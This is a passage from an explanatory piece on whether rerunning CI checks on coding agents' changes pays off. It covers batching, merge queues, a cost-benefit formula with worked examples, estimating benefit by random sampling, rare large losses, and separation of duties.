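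**Batching** combines several changes and tests them in one run. If the run passes, all of them can merge. If it fails, CI can test each change separately. For batches of *k* changes that each fail with probability *q*, independently of one another, the average number of runs per change is

1/k + 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Changes that fail | Runs per change, batches of 5 | Runs per change, batches of 10 |
|---|---|---|
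| 1% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 5% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| 25% | 0.96 | 1.04 |

When 1% of changes fail, testing them in batches of ten saves four runs out of five, but when a quarter fail, batching saves almost no runs or even adds some. Ghaleb found that about a quarter of CI runs on agents' pull requests didn't succeed. If an agent runs the team's checks before submitting its work, fewer batches fail, which reduces the number of independent runs needed.

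**A merge queue** puts approved changes in order and tests each one together with the current main version and all the changes ahead of it. It merges a change only if that combination passes. This catches conflicts between changes that pass their tests separately, such as the one over the renamed payment function.

If each run takes ten minutes and the queue tests one change at a time, it can merge six changes an hour. A faster queue tests several combinations at once, such as change A alone, A with B, and A with B and C. If all three runs pass, all three changes merge after ten minutes. If A fails, the queue throws away the other two results and tests B and C again without A. A flaky test at the front of the queue wastes the runs behind it in the same way. A merge queue saves time, but it saves machine costs only if it also batches several changes into one run.

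### Comparing cost and benefit

Suppose an agent's change has passed its own checks. Running the checks again pays off on average if

p × d × S > C + (1 − p) × f × A

where

- *p* is the chance that the change is faulty even though it passed the agent's own checks
- *d* is the chance that the second run catches such a fault
- *S* is the loss that the team avoids by catching the fault, minus the cost of repairing it
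- *C* is the cost of the run and its delay
- *f* is the chance that the second run rejects a correct change
- *A* is the cost of each false rejection.

The left side is the average saving per change and the right side is the average cost. *S* is smaller if a later check would probably catch the fault anyway, and larger if the agent will build other features on the faulty code.

In an example with invented figures, a second run costs $1, including delay. It rejects 2% of correct changes, and each false rejection costs $30, or 20 minutes of work at $90 an hour.

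| | Payment change | Change to text on a page |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a remaining fault (*p*) | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance that the second run catches it (*d*) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Loss avoided (*S*) | $2,000 | $100 |
| Average saving | $20 | $0.05 |
| Average cost | $1.57 | $1.59 |

Out of 100 payment changes, 5 are faulty and the second run catches 1 of them, which saves $2,000. The 100 runs cost $100, and about two false rejections cost another $57. The second run is therefore worthwhile, as it would be whenever each fault caught saved more than $157. For the text change, it would be worthwhile only if each fault caught saved more than about $3,190.

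Cheaper machines wouldn't change the decision about the text, because even if the run were free and instant, false rejections would cost 59 cents per change to save 5 cents. The false-rejection rate would have to fall from 2% to below 0.17% for a free run to be worthwhile. A team that wants to check small changes independently should repair or remove its flaky tests before it looks for cheaper CI.

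### Only the faults that remain

Only faults that survived the agent's own checks count toward *d*. A test suite that catches 90% of all faults may therefore have a *d* below 0.9, because the agent may already have run it and repaired most of what it found. If CI runs the same tests on the same code in the same environment, *d* is close to zero, and a second run wouldn't be worthwhile even for the payment change.

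The 15 untested edits among Hamdi and colleagues' 249 failed runs give a rough idea of what testing the final version adds. Rerunning the same tests could have caught at most those 15 faults, so *d* would be no more than 0.06. For the payment change, the saving would be

0.05 × 0.06 × $2,000 = $6

which is still more than $1.57. But suppose a stop hook already tests the final version, and a clean machine would catch only one in a hundred of the remaining faults. The saving then falls to $1, and the second run no longer pays for itself. The value of CI thus depends on what the harness has already done.

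The value of *d* is higher when CI runs a check that the agent didn't, such as the linter in CircleCI's Snake experiment. Four of the five games built without CI feedback failed in CI, so *p* × *d* was about 0.8, far above the 0.01 in the payment example. But the fault was only the wrong kind of quotation mark, so catching it avoided almost no loss, even though CI failed often.

A team can also raise *d* by adding tests that the agent hasn't seen, but if a separate agent writes them, *C* and *f* may rise too.

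The value of *p* also needs care because it depends on how often the agent's first solutions are right. By Luo and colleagues' averages, the *p* of 5% in the payment example fits an agent whose first solutions are right 90% of the time. If only half are right, *p* rises to about 30%, and the saving on each payment change is six times as large.

### Measuring the benefit with a sample

A team can estimate the product *p* × *d* directly, so it doesn't need to know *p* and *d* separately. It does the second run on a random sample of changes that passed the agent's checks and investigates every failure. The share of sampled changes in which the second run exposed a real fault is an estimate of *p* × *d*. The share that failed even though the code was correct is an estimate of (1 − *p*) × *f*.

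Suppose the team reruns 200 changes of one kind and 6 fail, of which 2 have real faults and 4 are false rejections. The estimate of *p* × *d* is 2/200, or 1%, and the average cost per run is $1 + 0.02 × $30 = $1.60. If catching a fault saves $2,000, the average saving per run is $20. If catching a fault saves only $100, the average saving is $1, so the second run isn't worthwhile.

However, two faults are very few, so the 95% confidence interval for *p* × *d* is wide, from about 0.12% to 3.6%. At $2,000 per fault, the second run pays off even at the bottom of that range, where it saves $2.40 per change. At $100 per fault, the saving could be anywhere from $0.12 to $3.60, so the team would need more data.

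As a rule of thumb, finding no real faults in second runs of *n* changes shows only that the true rate is probably below 3/*n*. For the text change, the saving exceeds the cost only if *p* × *d* is above about 1.6%, so about 190 clean reruns would justify dropping the second run. For the payment change, the threshold is about 0.08%, so the team would need about 3,800 clean reruns. A small shop may never make that many payment changes, so it is easier to keep running CI on all of them.

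The team has to choose the changes for a second run at random. If it reruns only those that look suspicious, it will overestimate the benefit for all the others. It should also keep separate figures for different kinds of work and start new ones when the model, the harness or the tests change. To avoid delay, the team can do the sampled runs after the merge, but any fault it finds will already be in the product.

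Many teams could get these figures without extra runs. If CI already checks every change, the team only needs to store the result of the agent's own last run next to the CI result for the same commit.

A sample can't reveal faults that both runs miss. If the second run never finds anything, the agent may be very good or the tests may be very weak. The second run isn't worth its cost in either case, but if the tests are weak, the team needs better ones.

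### Large losses and formal duties

The average loss is a poor guide when the largest losses are rare. If one payment fault in a thousand costs the shop $1 million, it adds $1,000 to the average loss per fault. A team that estimates *S* from its last 50 payment faults has about a 95% chance of having seen no such fault, in which case it will set *S* too low. The shop also might not survive such a loss, which would make it sensible to pay more for checks than the average saving justifies.

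The rule also treats each change separately, but an agent that makes the same update in a thousand projects may make the same mistake in all of them, so the losses would occur together. Sampling works well here because testing a few projects before merging the rest is likely to expose the mistake.

A company may also have to prove to an auditor that an independent system tested every change. In that case, rerunning the checks on only a sample of changes won't be enough, and the record of each second run is useful even if those runs never find a fault.

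Separation of duties means that the person who makes a change can't also approve it. Coding agents make this harder to judge, because a pull request from a colleague's account may contain an agent's work. *Who Approved This?* asked the startup's two engineers whether they could tell when one did. If the agent counts as a tool, a person who gives it a task and then reviews the result is reviewing their own work, as *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* points out. Running the tests again doesn't help, because separation of duties concerns who approves the change, not whether it works.
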